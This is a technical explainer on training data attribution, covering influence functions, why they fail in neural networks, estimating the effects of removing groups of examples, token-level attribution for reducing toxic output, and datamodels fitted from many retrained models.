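# Attributing Model Behaviour to Training Data through Groups, Distributions and Training Dynamics

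## What a pointwise influence score measures and what it leaves out

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on its training data. It might be used to find which documents led a language model to a false answer, or which mislabelled photographs confuse an image classifier. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu et al., 2025) breaks the problem into the behaviour to explain, the unit of data to credit or blame, and the way of measuring the link between them. In most of the literature, the unit is a single training example, and the result is one number per example, called the pointwise influence score. This score has a clear meaning in simple models, but its meaning is much less clear in neural networks.

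### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, its *parameters*, that determine its output for any input. A toy network has a few thousand parameters and a large language model has billions. The output might be a label for a photograph or, in a language model, a probability for each word that might come next. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs fit a set of examples. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on an example. For a language model, it is high when the model gave the actual next word a low probability. The *gradient* of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Slightly decreasing the parameters with positive entries and increasing those with negative entries therefore lowers the loss.

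Training repeats that move many thousands of times. A gradient over the whole dataset would take too long to compute at every step, so each step uses a small random selection of examples, a *batch*:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{B}\sum_{i \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_i(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters after $t$ steps, $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the loss on example $i$, $B$ is the batch size and $\eta$ is the step size. The starting values of the parameters and the make-up of the batches are random. A *seed* is the number that fixes these random choices, and two runs on the same data with different seeds generally produce different models. Developers usually save copies of the parameters, called *checkpoints*, during training. Language models first learn to predict the next word across a very large body of text, which is called *pretraining*. They are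 then trained more briefly on a smaller and more deliberately chosen dataset, which is called *fine-tuning*.

### The leave-one-out effect and its shortcut

Attribution needs a *measurement*, a number $m(\theta)$ that stands for the behaviour in question. Often it is the loss on one particular answer. The *leave-one-out effect* of a training example $z$ is the change in that number when someone deletes $z$ and trains again:

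$$m(\theta_{-z}) - m(\theta)$$

If the measurement is the loss on a correct answer, a positive effect means the model does worse without $z$, so $z$ was helping.

Computing this for every example requires retraining the model once per example. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026) used a very simple model, with 6,810 training points in each of five data splits. Full leave-one-out retraining would have taken about 24 hours, compared with 75 seconds for an estimate. For a language model that takes weeks to train once, retraining for every example is infeasible.

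The estimate comes from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it into deep learning. Instead of deleting $z$, they change its weight by an infinitesimal amount $\epsilon$ and compute how fast the best parameters move. At the minimum $\hat\theta$ of the average loss, the gradient is zero. With the extra weight on $z$, the minimum shifts by some small $\Delta$ to a point where the two gradients cancel:

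$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla \ell_z(\hat\theta) \approx 0$$

$H$ is the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the average loss, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Solving for $\Delta$ gives $-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla \ell_z$. Each of the $n$ examples carries weight $1/n$ in the average, so deletion corresponds to $\epsilon = -1/n$, and the change in the measurement is approximately

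$$\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_z(\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence function, up to conventions of sign and scale. Its last factor, the gradient of the example's loss, is the pull that $z$ exerts on the parameters, and it is almost zero for an example that the model already fits perfectly. The inverse Hessian converts the removal of that pull into a change in the parameters. Koh and Liang describe it as the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the loss curves steeply, the parameters move little, and where it is nearly flat, even a weak pull moves them a long way. The gradient of the measurement then determines how much this change affects the behaviour under study.

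The arithmetic is easy to follow in a model with one parameter, which predicts the same number for every example. If the loss is half the squared error, the best parameter is the mean of the data. For the data 2, 3, 4, 5 and 11, the mean is 5. Deleting 11 lowers it to 3.5, a leave-one-out effect of −1.5. The gradient of the loss on 11 is $5 - 11 = -6$, the Hessian is 1 and $n$ is 5, so the formula gives −1.2. This estimate has the right sign but is a fifth too small, because the formula extrapolates linearly from an infinitesimal change to a full deletion. With thousands of examples, the error in this model would be negligible.

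### Why neural networks break the derivation

The derivation requires that training has reached a single, stable minimum and that the Hessian has an inverse, which it does when the loss curves upward in every direction. The change must also be small. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, meets these conditions when its training includes a penalty on large parameters. In that setting, Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual effects matched closely for the 500 most influential images in a set of handwritten digits.

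Neural networks usually meet none of the conditions on the minimum. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, and developers often stop training before the loss has settled. The loss is flat in some directions of parameter space and curves downward in others, so the Hessian may have no inverse. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that the formula is then undefined. Practitioners therefore add a small constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, which is called *damping*, and often replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation with no downward curvature. They also approximate the inverse, because the matrix has one row and one column per parameter and is far too big to invert directly. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used such approximations in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to apply influence functions to models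 with up to 52 billion parameters.

The patched score may still not predict the effect of retraining. Koh and Liang reported a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual effects in an image network that had not converged, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, and they restarted each retraining from the trained model instead of from scratch. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested a range of architectures and found that estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones.

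*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) separates this mismatch into five sources. Retraining from scratch can reach a different minimum from the one where the formula was evaluated. Damping keeps the parameters near their old values, which real retraining does not do. A network whose training stopped early also keeps improving when training resumes, for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. The other two sources are approximation errors, from treating a curve as a straight line and from solving only roughly for the inverse Hessian. Across tasks from regression to a small language model, these approximation errors accounted for the smaller part of the mismatch.

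So, they argue, the formula is a decent estimate of something else, the *proximal Bregman response function*. Write $\theta^s$ for the parameters at which training actually stopped and $f(\theta, x_i)$ for the model's output on input $x_i$. The response consists of the parameters that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} D_i\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell_z(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\theta^s\rVert^2$$

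The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, penalises any departure from the trained model's predictions. For common losses, this amounts to training on the model's own outputs instead of the true labels. The middle term raises the loss on $z$, and the last keeps the parameters close to their trained values. Together, the three terms approximate removing what the model learned from $z$ while changing everything else as little as possible.

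In experiments by Bae and colleagues, influence estimates matched the proximal response much better than they matched retraining. On handwritten digits, estimates for a simple fully connected network correlated at −0.55 with retraining from scratch, at 0.22 with retraining from the finished model, and at 0.98 with the proximal response. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, the figures were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. The comparison used 20 deletions per network, and one network's rank correlation with the proximal response was only 0.52, so the match was not always close. Bae and colleagues rightly point out that finding mislabelled or influential examples does not require exact retraining predictions, but the estimates still do not establish what would have happened had the data never been there.

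### Joint effects, chance and time

Even a perfect leave-one-out score doesn't measure the effect of removing several examples at once. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) notes that the first-order approximation behind influence functions is exactly equivalent to assuming that effects add. This assumption fails even in the one-parameter model above. Deleting 11 lowers the mean by 1.5 and deleting 2 raises it by 0.75, which sums to −0.75, yet deleting both lowers it by 1. Duplicates make the gap much larger. If two copies of one document are a model's only source for a fact, deleting either copy changes almost nothing, but deleting both removes the fact. *GRASP* (2026) calls the additive form "brittle" for this reason in corpora full of duplicates and clusters of related text. Koh and Liang had already left open how a whole subpopulation, such as the patients of one hospital, affects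 a model. The remaining questions are what would happen without a whole set of examples and which set matters most.

The score also treats the trained model as a fixed consequence of the data, although different training runs on the same data can produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) gives a small regression example in which removing a certain point barely moves the average prediction but sharply widens the spread of predictions between runs. A score that measures only the average effect misses that point's importance. One possible response is to hold the seed fixed, as *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does to study how one specific model would have turned out on different data. Fixing the seed makes an exact answer possible in principle, but the answer applies only to that run. Anyone planning to train again needs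 to know how the data change the whole range of models that training might produce.

The formula also uses the final parameters without accounting for the order in which the model saw the examples. An early example may have taught the model something that thousands of later examples made redundant, and its score at the end of training can then be close to zero. An example's effect may also change sign during training. Determining when an example mattered, and whether it always pushed the model in the same direction, requires earlier checkpoints or a method that follows the updates step by step.

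### Three meanings of "distributional"

Researchers use the word for quite different things, and it pays to keep them apart.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues use "distribution" to mean the spread of values a measurement takes across training runs with the same dataset but different seeds. They define an example's *distributional influence* as the difference between this distribution with the example in the dataset and without it. The difference can be a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or a Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

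*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) uses a distribution over model parameters, the Bayesian posterior, which assigns a probability to every parameter setting given the data. The method starts from one checkpoint, takes noisy training steps to sample many settings near it, and computes the covariance across those samples between the loss on a training example and the measurement. A strong covariance means that the measurement tends to shift with how well a setting fits the example. The method needs no inverse Hessian and no retraining, but it describes the variation among settings near one trained model, which may not resemble the variation between independent training runs.

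The *training distribution*, by contrast, is the make-up of the data themselves. Using hospital records, Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 24 children from a training set of 20,000 patients, so that three of the four who remained had been readmitted. The trained model misclassified many children in the test set, and for one such error the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential examples. The removal changed the population behind the data, and describing that change requires neither a second seed nor a posterior.

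### Removing, reweighting and replacing

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) separates three interventions that discussions of "the effect of the data" tend to conflate. The effect of removing an example is the change $m(\theta_{-z}) - m(\theta)$, taken over the randomness of training. The effect of reweighting an example is the derivative $\partial m(\theta_\epsilon)/\partial\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$, where the example's weight is $1+\epsilon$. The effect of replacing a mixture is $m(\theta_{w'}) - m(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new proportions of the data sources. An estimate of one effect does not justify a claim about another. The influence function is a reweighting derivative, so using it to estimate the effect of removal already requires extrapolation. Replacing a mixture adds data as well as removing it, so a claim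 about its effect depends on the added data and the training budget.

Coalson and colleagues studied toxic output in a language model with 160 million parameters. Removing the 10% of documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts text. Suppressing particular toxic passages during training reduced toxicity by a factor of four to ten. The document scores had mixed the influence of the harmful passages with that of common function words and stray tokens.

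Matlin and colleagues also set out what evidence each kind of claim needs, and how far that evidence goes:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| These data contributed to the behaviour | An attribution estimate with a stated target and intervention | Whether the same data would help in later training |
| A certain property of the data explains the contribution | Inspection of content, wording and structure, with rival explanations | Whether the model really depends on that property |
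| The relationship predicts new outcomes | Predictions checked on evidence that played no part in building them | Whether changing the data would have the expected effect |
| Changing the data helps | A comparison that isolates the change, on the target and on other abilities | Whether the explanation was right, and whether the policy works elsewhere |
| The data shaped the model's internal computation | A separately validated account linking data, internal representations and behaviour | Which data to train on next |

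The position paper contains no new experiments, but the distinctions do not depend on any. Most pointwise scores support only the top row.

### Testing scores by retraining

Attribution methods disagree with one another, so they need to be checked against actual training runs. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned language models and found little agreement between families of methods, such as gradient-based and word-overlap methods.

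The standard check is the *linear datamodeling score* of Park and colleagues. The tester draws random, equal-sized subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records the measurement. The method under test predicts each outcome by summing the scores of the examples in the subset, with the sign set so that a higher total means a higher measurement. A Spearman correlation compares the predicted and measured orderings of the subsets. A value of 1 means the orderings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The final score is the average correlation over many test questions.

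All this retraining is expensive. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, used 100 subsets, and with five seeds for each, a common choice, that makes 500 training runs. The seeds matter because chance can swamp the signal. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, define $\lambda$ (not the damping constant above) as the variance due to the seed divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. It came to 3.43 for an image classifier, 0.19 for a language-understanding task and 0.39 for a small language model. With $R$ seeds per subset, an ordinary correlation shrinks from its true value $\rho$ to

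$$\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

For the image classifier, a method with a true correlation of 0.50 would score only about 0.39 with five seeds per subset, and using more subsets would not close the gap. Vary and colleagues estimate the seed noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it. Their correction reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

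Rank correlation doesn't measure size, as *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, so a method can order the subsets perfectly and still be wrong about how much the measurement would change. Random subsets also seldom resemble the sets people want to remove, such as every document on one topic, so a high score doesn't show that a method works on those sets.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested that more targeted case. They trained pairs of small language models, one on a full corpus and one without the sentences that carried a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test items that only the full model got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential training sentences had the property. The best results reached 86% for one pattern ("there are few cars") but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself", where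 a plain keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, the best result was 35%. Each model was trained with only one seed, so some of the variation may be noise. A low figure also doesn't prove the scores wrong, because a sentence can make an answer more likely without stating the fact. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as "Paris" without "France".

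## Estimating the effect of removing a group of examples

People who curate training data usually remove groups of examples, such as a website, one annotator's work or every document on a topic. They need to know the *group effect*, the change in the measurement when they retrain without a set $S$ of examples. The estimate that takes the least compute is the sum of the influence scores of the examples in $S$. The derivation of the influence function shows where this sum comes from and what it leaves out.

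### Why influence adds up

When every example in $S$, instead of just one, gets the small extra weight $\epsilon$, the resulting shift $\Delta$ in the best parameters satisfies

$$\Big(H + \epsilon\sum_{i\in S}\nabla^2\ell_i\Big)\Delta \;+\; \epsilon\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i \;\approx\; 0$$

$H$ is again the Hessian of the average loss, and $\nabla^2\ell_i$ is the curvature that example $i$ contributes. The influence function drops the second term in the bracket, because it multiplies $\epsilon$ by $\Delta$ and both are tiny. As before, deletion corresponds to $\epsilon=-1/n$, so the estimated group effect is

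$$m(\theta_{-S}) - m(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$$

Each term of this sum is the influence of one example. That influence doesn't depend on which other examples are removed, because every term uses the same Hessian and the same gradient of the measurement.

Additivity is convenient because, once the scores are computed, one can estimate any group's effect by adding its members' scores and find the highest-scoring group of a given size by taking the top of the ranking. However, according to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), the ranking ignores interactions between examples and counts near-duplicates more than once.

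For a large group, the dropped term is no longer tiny. Deleting examples also deletes the curvature they contributed, so the remaining data resist change less. Keeping the term gives

$$\Delta \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_{i\notin S}\nabla^2\ell_i\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i$$

This is a *Newton step*, which moves the parameters to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the slope and curvature of the loss on the remaining examples at the current parameters. Summed influence has the same form, except that the curvature comes from all $n$ examples.

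### An example with ten numbers

Suppose a model predicts the mean of ten numbers, four equal to 1 and six equal to 0, so its prediction is 0.4. The loss is half the squared error. Removing the four 1s leaves only zeros, so the mean changes by −0.40.

The gradient on each 1 is $0.4-1=-0.6$ and the Hessian is 1, so each 1 has an influence of $-0.6/10=-0.06$. The four influences sum to $-0.24$. The Newton step divides the same total gradient, $-2.4$, by the curvature of the six remaining numbers instead of all ten. This gives $-2.4/6=-0.40$, which is exact because the loss is quadratic.

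Most of the shortfall in the sum comes from *interaction*, the part of a group effect that the separate effects miss. Deleting a single 1 and recomputing the mean changes it by −0.067, so even exact leave-one-out scores would sum to only −0.267. When the 1s are deleted one after another, the first deletion lowers the mean by 0.067 and the last lowers it by 0.143, because each number has more weight in the mean when fewer remain.

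The Newton step accounts for this, but it requires a new inverse Hessian for every group. Its estimates are also not additive across examples, so choosing the top-ranked examples no longer guarantees the best group.

### How summed influence performs on real data

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tried to make the sum as inaccurate as possible. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets, ranging from 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish to 55,000 handwritten digits. In each dataset they built 1,700 groups, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training data. Most groups were deliberately coherent, with members that shared a feature value, fell into one cluster, belonged to one class or all changed the loss on a test example in the same direction.

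The sum did much better than they expected. Its rank correlation with the results of retraining was between 0.89 and 0.99. But the predicted sizes were often far off, and were nearly always too small except for groups with a negative predicted effect on the loss of a test example. A Newton step came close to the actual effect on most of the datasets where they tried it, so the main source of error was leaving the Hessian unchanged. These results support using summed influence to decide which of several groups matters most, at least in logistic regression, but not to estimate how much the behaviour would change.

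Koh and colleagues then studied groups that arose naturally. In a task about whether a chemical causes a disease, the labels came from *labelling functions*, simple rules that label some texts and abstain on the rest. The texts labelled by each rule formed a group. A rule's influence increased with the number of texts it labelled, but not with its accuracy. This is partly because each rule gave only positive or only negative labels, so removing a rule that labelled many texts changed the class balance and helped one class at the expense of the other.

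The other case was a dataset in which crowdworkers had written sentences that agreed with, contradicted or were neutral towards a given sentence. The number of examples a worker had written did not predict that worker's influence. The most prolific worker had written 35,000, and retraining without those examples made overall test performance worse. Some workers' examples improved performance on one genre of text and lowered it on another. The classifier chose correctly among three answers only 50.4% of the time, so these results might not hold for a better one.

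### Why the ranking survives and when it fails

Summed influence gets the order of the effects right even though it gets their sizes so wrong, but Koh and colleagues could prove this only in special cases. In one case, the group is $k$ copies of one example and the measurement is a linear classifier's prediction on a test input. The Newton estimate then equals the summed influence divided by $1-kh$, where $h$ is the example's *leverage*, the share of the curvature in its own direction that one copy supplies. The same algebra works for the ten numbers, where each 1 has a leverage of 0.1, so the estimate for a group of four is $-0.24/(1-0.4) = -0.40$.

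Dividing by a number below 1 makes the estimate larger, which explains the underestimation. But the Newton estimate is at most $1+\sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times the summed influence, where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large parameters and $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. On a graph of one estimate against the other, every such group therefore lies between two straight lines through the origin, a restriction that Koh and colleagues call the *cone constraint*. A strong penalty narrows the cone, which makes the two rankings agree.

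They proved a similar constraint, up to small error terms, for any group when the measurement is the loss on the removed examples themselves. But the cones in their experiments were far too wide to explain correlations above 0.89, and there is no cone when the group is mixed and the measurement is a test prediction. They constructed synthetic data on which the summed influence and the Newton estimate had opposite signs. In a second counterexample, every group consisted of copies of a single example, yet the correlation was low. Removing some groups left many similar examples in the training data and removing others left almost none, so the factor $1/(1-kh)$ varied widely between groups.

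Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, offer a likely explanation for the good rankings and a correction that takes little compute. They divide each example's influence by $1-h_i$, where $h_i$ is the example's leverage, and add up the results, which amounts to summing single-example Newton steps. If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every group's total by about the same factor. The plain sums are then too small but still rank the groups in the right order.

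When leverage varies, plain influence can rank groups in the wrong order. This happened in a classifier of cats and dogs, where different ways of choosing groups led to very different errors. The rescaled version stayed accurate. It also beat plain influence on the four other classification tasks tested, with removals of 0.1% to 5% of the data. Its advantage was greatest when the model had roughly as many parameters as examples, or more. The two methods agreed when there were many more examples than parameters, or when the penalty was strong.

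In logistic regression the correction adds almost no computation, because influence functions already require the inverse Hessian that gives the leverage. But the rescaled score is still a sum, so on the ten numbers it gives −0.267, the total of the exact leave-one-out effects, and misses the interaction entirely. The accuracy guarantee that Rubinstein and Hopkins prove assumes that different examples move the parameters in nearly unrelated directions, and a group of duplicates is the clearest violation of that assumption. All their experiments used logistic regression.

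### Two second-order corrections

The influence function approximates the parameters as a linear function of the examples' weights, and the measurement as a linear function of the parameters. Each approximation can be replaced with a nonlinear one.

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, replace the first. They keep the total weight of the data constant, so that when the group loses weight, the other examples gain it. With $p$ as the group's share of the data and $H_S$ as the average Hessian within the group, the parameters move by approximately $\epsilon\theta_1+\epsilon^2\theta_2$, where

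$$\theta_1 = -\frac{1}{1-p}\,\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla\ell_i, \qquad \theta_2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\big(I - H^{-1}H_S\big)\theta_1$$

and $\epsilon=-1$ deletes the group. The first term is ordinary summed influence, stretched by $1/(1-p)$. The second corrects for any difference between the group's curvature and that of the whole dataset. All ten numbers have the same curvature, so $\theta_2$ is zero, and the stretch alone turns −0.24 into the correct −0.40. Because the stretch is the same for all groups of a given size, only $\theta_2$ can change how they rank.

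In a logistic regression on handwritten digits, this correction improved the estimate's correlation with retraining results by over 55% when half the training data was removed. It helped less with small random groups. With groups drawn from a single class, it improved the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. But in a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither the first-order nor the second-order estimate correlated significantly with retraining results.

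Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, leave the parameter shift linear and add the curvature of the measurement. Write $u_i=H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i$ for the shift due to one example, before dividing by $n$, and $H_m$ for the Hessian of the measurement. Their estimate of the effect of removing $S$ is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in S}\nabla m^{\top}u_i \;+\; \frac{1}{2n^2}\sum_{i,j\in S}\kappa(i,j), \qquad \kappa(i,j)=u_i^{\top}H_m\,u_j$$

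When the measurement is a loss, $\kappa$ is positive for a redundant pair, whose members shift the parameters in ways that affect the loss similarly. If both examples are helpful, adding them lowers the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects, and deleting them raises it by more. For a complementary pair, $\kappa$ is negative, and adding both lowers the loss by more than that sum. The terms with $i=j$ only correct each example's own effect.

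For logistic regression with labels 0 and 1, the pairwise term is the product of the two prediction errors and a measure of how similar the two inputs are. The error is the predicted probability minus the label, so it is negative for every example labelled 1 and positive for every example labelled 0. Two similar inputs are therefore redundant if they share a label. If their labels differ, they are complementary, because together they show where the boundary between the classes lies.

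The two corrections fix different errors. Suppose the measurement in the ten-number example is half the squared error on a held-out 1. Removing the four 1s raises this measurement from 0.18 to 0.50.

| Estimate | Change in the mean | Change in the held-out loss |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | −0.40 | +0.32 |
| Summed influence | −0.24 | +0.144 |
| Rescaled influence (Rubinstein and Hopkins) | −0.267 | +0.16 |
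| Curved parameter shift (Basu and colleagues) | −0.40 | +0.24 |
| Curved measurement (Heo and colleagues) | −0.24 | +0.173 |
| Newton step, with the loss recomputed at the new mean | −0.40 | +0.32 |

The pairwise term cannot improve the estimate for the mean, because the mean is linear in the parameters and so has no curvature. For the held-out loss, it removes only a small part of the error. Both corrections together would give the exact answer of +0.32.

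In neural networks, however, combining the two corrections did not help. Heo and colleagues compared the estimates with retraining from scratch on six pairs of datasets and models, covering image classification and regression. The models ranged from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. The groups consisted of similar examples, whose joint effect is hard to estimate by adding up individual influences. The pairwise correction had the highest rank correlation with retraining in all six tests, improving on first-order influence by up to 0.67. Adding the correction of Basu and colleagues either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially. Heo and colleagues argue that a neural network's best parameters may not vary smoothly with the weights of the examples, so a second-order expansion of the parameters in those weights is unstable. The loss does vary smoothly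 with the parameters.

Retraining may also be the wrong target for such estimates, since influence functions match the proximal response much better than they match retraining. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) takes this view, and its correction for groups targets the proximal response.

### Choosing training data with the pairwise term

A sum of individual influences that double-counts duplicates should also be a poor way to choose training data, because the highest-scoring examples tend to resemble one another. Heo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of seven target tasks, they chose 13,534 examples from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. Their procedure adds one example at a time, weighing its individual influence against its overlap with the examples already chosen.

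| Selection method | Grade-school mathematics | Algebra questions | Average over seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.75 | 24.65 | 63.00 |
| Highest summed influence | 19.35 | 20.63 | 57.31 |
| Influence with the pairwise term | 52.69 | 30.94 | 66.85 |

Selection by summed influence did worse than random on six of the seven tasks. The same pipeline with the pairwise term beat random selection on all seven and every other method on five. On grade-school mathematics, two methods that only looked for examples similar to the task scored higher, at about 58. Since the pairwise term was the only difference from summed influence, that comparison is strong evidence that redundancy was making the selection worse, but it doesn't test whether the predicted effects are the right size.

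*GRASP* takes a similar approach to pretraining data. It scores a set of documents by their summed relevance to a target, adjusted by weighted measures of how much pairs of documents overlap. To reduce computation, it represents each document by a compact summary of the model's final layer instead of a full gradient. In tests that retrained a 50-million-parameter model on many subsets of the data, GRASP's predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.361 with the results, compared with 0.174 for the best additive method. This correlation is still modest. GRASP's relevance scores also differ from the additive method's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of adjusting for overlap.

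### Choosing the unit

All these methods take the group as given. But the choice of unit affects both the cost of attribution and what it can find.

*Generalized Group Data Attribution* (Ley, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) divides the training data into groups in advance, mainly for speed. Computing a separate gradient for every example is slow, whereas a single pass over a batch gives the sum of its gradients. Because influence is additive, that sum is enough to score the batch as a group. This is 10 to 50 times faster in many settings, but the group's score is still the sum of its examples' individual scores, so it contains no information about interactions. Ley and colleagues also favour groups on conceptual grounds, because removing one example out of billions should barely change a well-behaved model, so the effect of a single example may be too small to mean anything.

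How Ley and colleagues formed the groups mattered a great deal. When they grouped examples randomly in sets of 64, even the highest-scoring groups had roughly equal numbers of examples with positive and negative scores, which partly cancel. Clustering examples by their gradients grouped those with similar effects together. Using clusters of 1,024, they removed the lowest-scoring 75% of a standard set of small photographs and retrained a model on the rest. It was 87.5% accurate, compared with 74.4% when they scored the images individually, and the scoring took 35 seconds instead of 492.

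The results for finding mislabelled examples were mixed. On the photographs, groups of 256 did as well as individual scores. On handwritten digits, the same method's detection score fell from 0.637 to 0.529, where 0.5 is no better than chance. This is a risk with large groups, because a group's score cannot identify one bad label among many good ones.

The unit can also be smaller than an example. A language model's loss on a document is the sum of its losses on the *tokens*, the words and word fragments that make up the text, so by additivity a document's score splits into one score per token. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, turned to tokens after removing whole documents had done little to reduce toxic output. They subtracted each token's influence on harmless text from its influence on toxic text, so that common words largely cancelled out. They then flagged up to 2%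 of all tokens, including the immediate neighbours of high-scoring ones, and trained a new model with a penalty for predicting them. In the model with 160 million parameters, the share of prompts that led to at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 56% to 5%.

This is a far larger reduction than document removal achieved, but the unit was not the only thing that changed. The scores were different, and penalising a token is not the same as removing it. Coalson and colleagues partly separated these factors in a model with 410 million parameters:

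| Treatment of the flagged tokens | Weight of their loss | Prompts with a toxic completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 58% |
| Ignored | 0 | 26% |
| Penalised | −1 | 9% |

When training ignores a token, the model no longer learns to predict it but still reads it as context for later words. The drop to 26% reflects both the finer unit and the better scores. The further drop to 9% comes from training the model against the tokens, so it is not evidence of how the model would have behaved if it had never seen them. The penalty also made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, and this effect was larger in models with a billion parameters.

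Even at the scale of tokens, the result depended on how much text was flagged. When Coalson and colleagues flagged only the high-scoring tokens, 43% of prompts still led to a toxic completion. Also flagging one neighbouring token reduced this to 9%, but flagging two raised it to 45%, probably because the penalty then covered too much harmless text.

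## Learning to predict behaviour from the training subset

Influence functions and their corrections for groups start from one trained model and extrapolate from its gradients. Another approach is to treat training as a black box, train many models on different subsets of the data, measure how each one behaves, and fit a function that predicts the measurement from the subset. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) calls such a function a *datamodel*.

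### The datamodel procedure

Their main experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, each containing the same fraction $\alpha$ of it.
2. Train a model from scratch on each subset.
3. Record the measurement for each model. Ilyas and colleagues used the margin on one test photograph, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class.
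4. Write each subset as a list of indicators, with $z_i=1$ if example $i$ is in the subset and $z_i=0$ if not, and fit a regression that predicts the measurement from the indicators.
5. Check the predictions on new subsets that played no part in the fit.

The simplest regression is linear:

$$\hat v(z)=\beta_0+\sum_i \beta_i z_i$$

The coefficient $\beta_i$ is the predicted change in the measurement when example $i$ joins the subset, whatever else the subset contains. A leave-one-out effect has the opposite sign because it describes removing the example. If a fair coin toss decides whether each example enters a subset, then with enough runs, ordinary least squares sets $\beta_i$ to the average measurement over subsets that contain $i$ minus the average over subsets that don't. The coefficient therefore measures what an example contributes to datasets about half the full size, whereas a leave-one-out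 effect measures its contribution to the full dataset. Because every run uses a new seed, the coefficient also averages over seeds, so it describes a training procedure rather than one particular model.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks, each on half of the training data. Each network took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, so a machine with eight processors could train 40,000 a day, or all 300,000 in about a week. Including networks trained on subsets of three other sizes, the total exceeded three million. The same networks can be used for every test photograph, and only the regression has to be run separately for each one. The regression included a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. Without it, a fit to 300,000 networks predicted worse than a penalised fit to 10,000.

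On new half-sized subsets, the predictions correlated at more than 0.99 with the actual margins averaged over 100 networks per subset. Part of this correlation reflects differences between the pooled test photographs, since some are easy for any network, but the relationship also held for individual photographs. In a harder test, Ilyas and colleagues removed chosen sets of 10 to 1,280 photographs from the full training set. Predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.96, and at 0.90 in a dataset of satellite images. This accuracy makes datamodels useful for finding small sets of examples that determine a prediction. Ilyas and colleagues admit that they have little justification to expect a linear function to work so well.

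### Redundant and complementary sources

A linear datamodel assigns each example or source a fixed contribution, and two small cases show where this fails. In both, the measurement $v(S)$ is 1 if the model trained on the set $S$ answers a certain question correctly and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose three websites each state the fact that answers the question, and any one of them is enough. As with duplicate documents, each leave-one-out effect is zero, but removing all three sites lowers $v$ from 1 to 0.

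Suppose the answer requires two facts, such as the town where someone was born and the country that town is in, and each fact appears on only one site. Removing either site loses the answer, so each leave-one-out effect is −1. These effects sum to −2, but removing both sites has an effect of only −1, because there is only one answer to lose.

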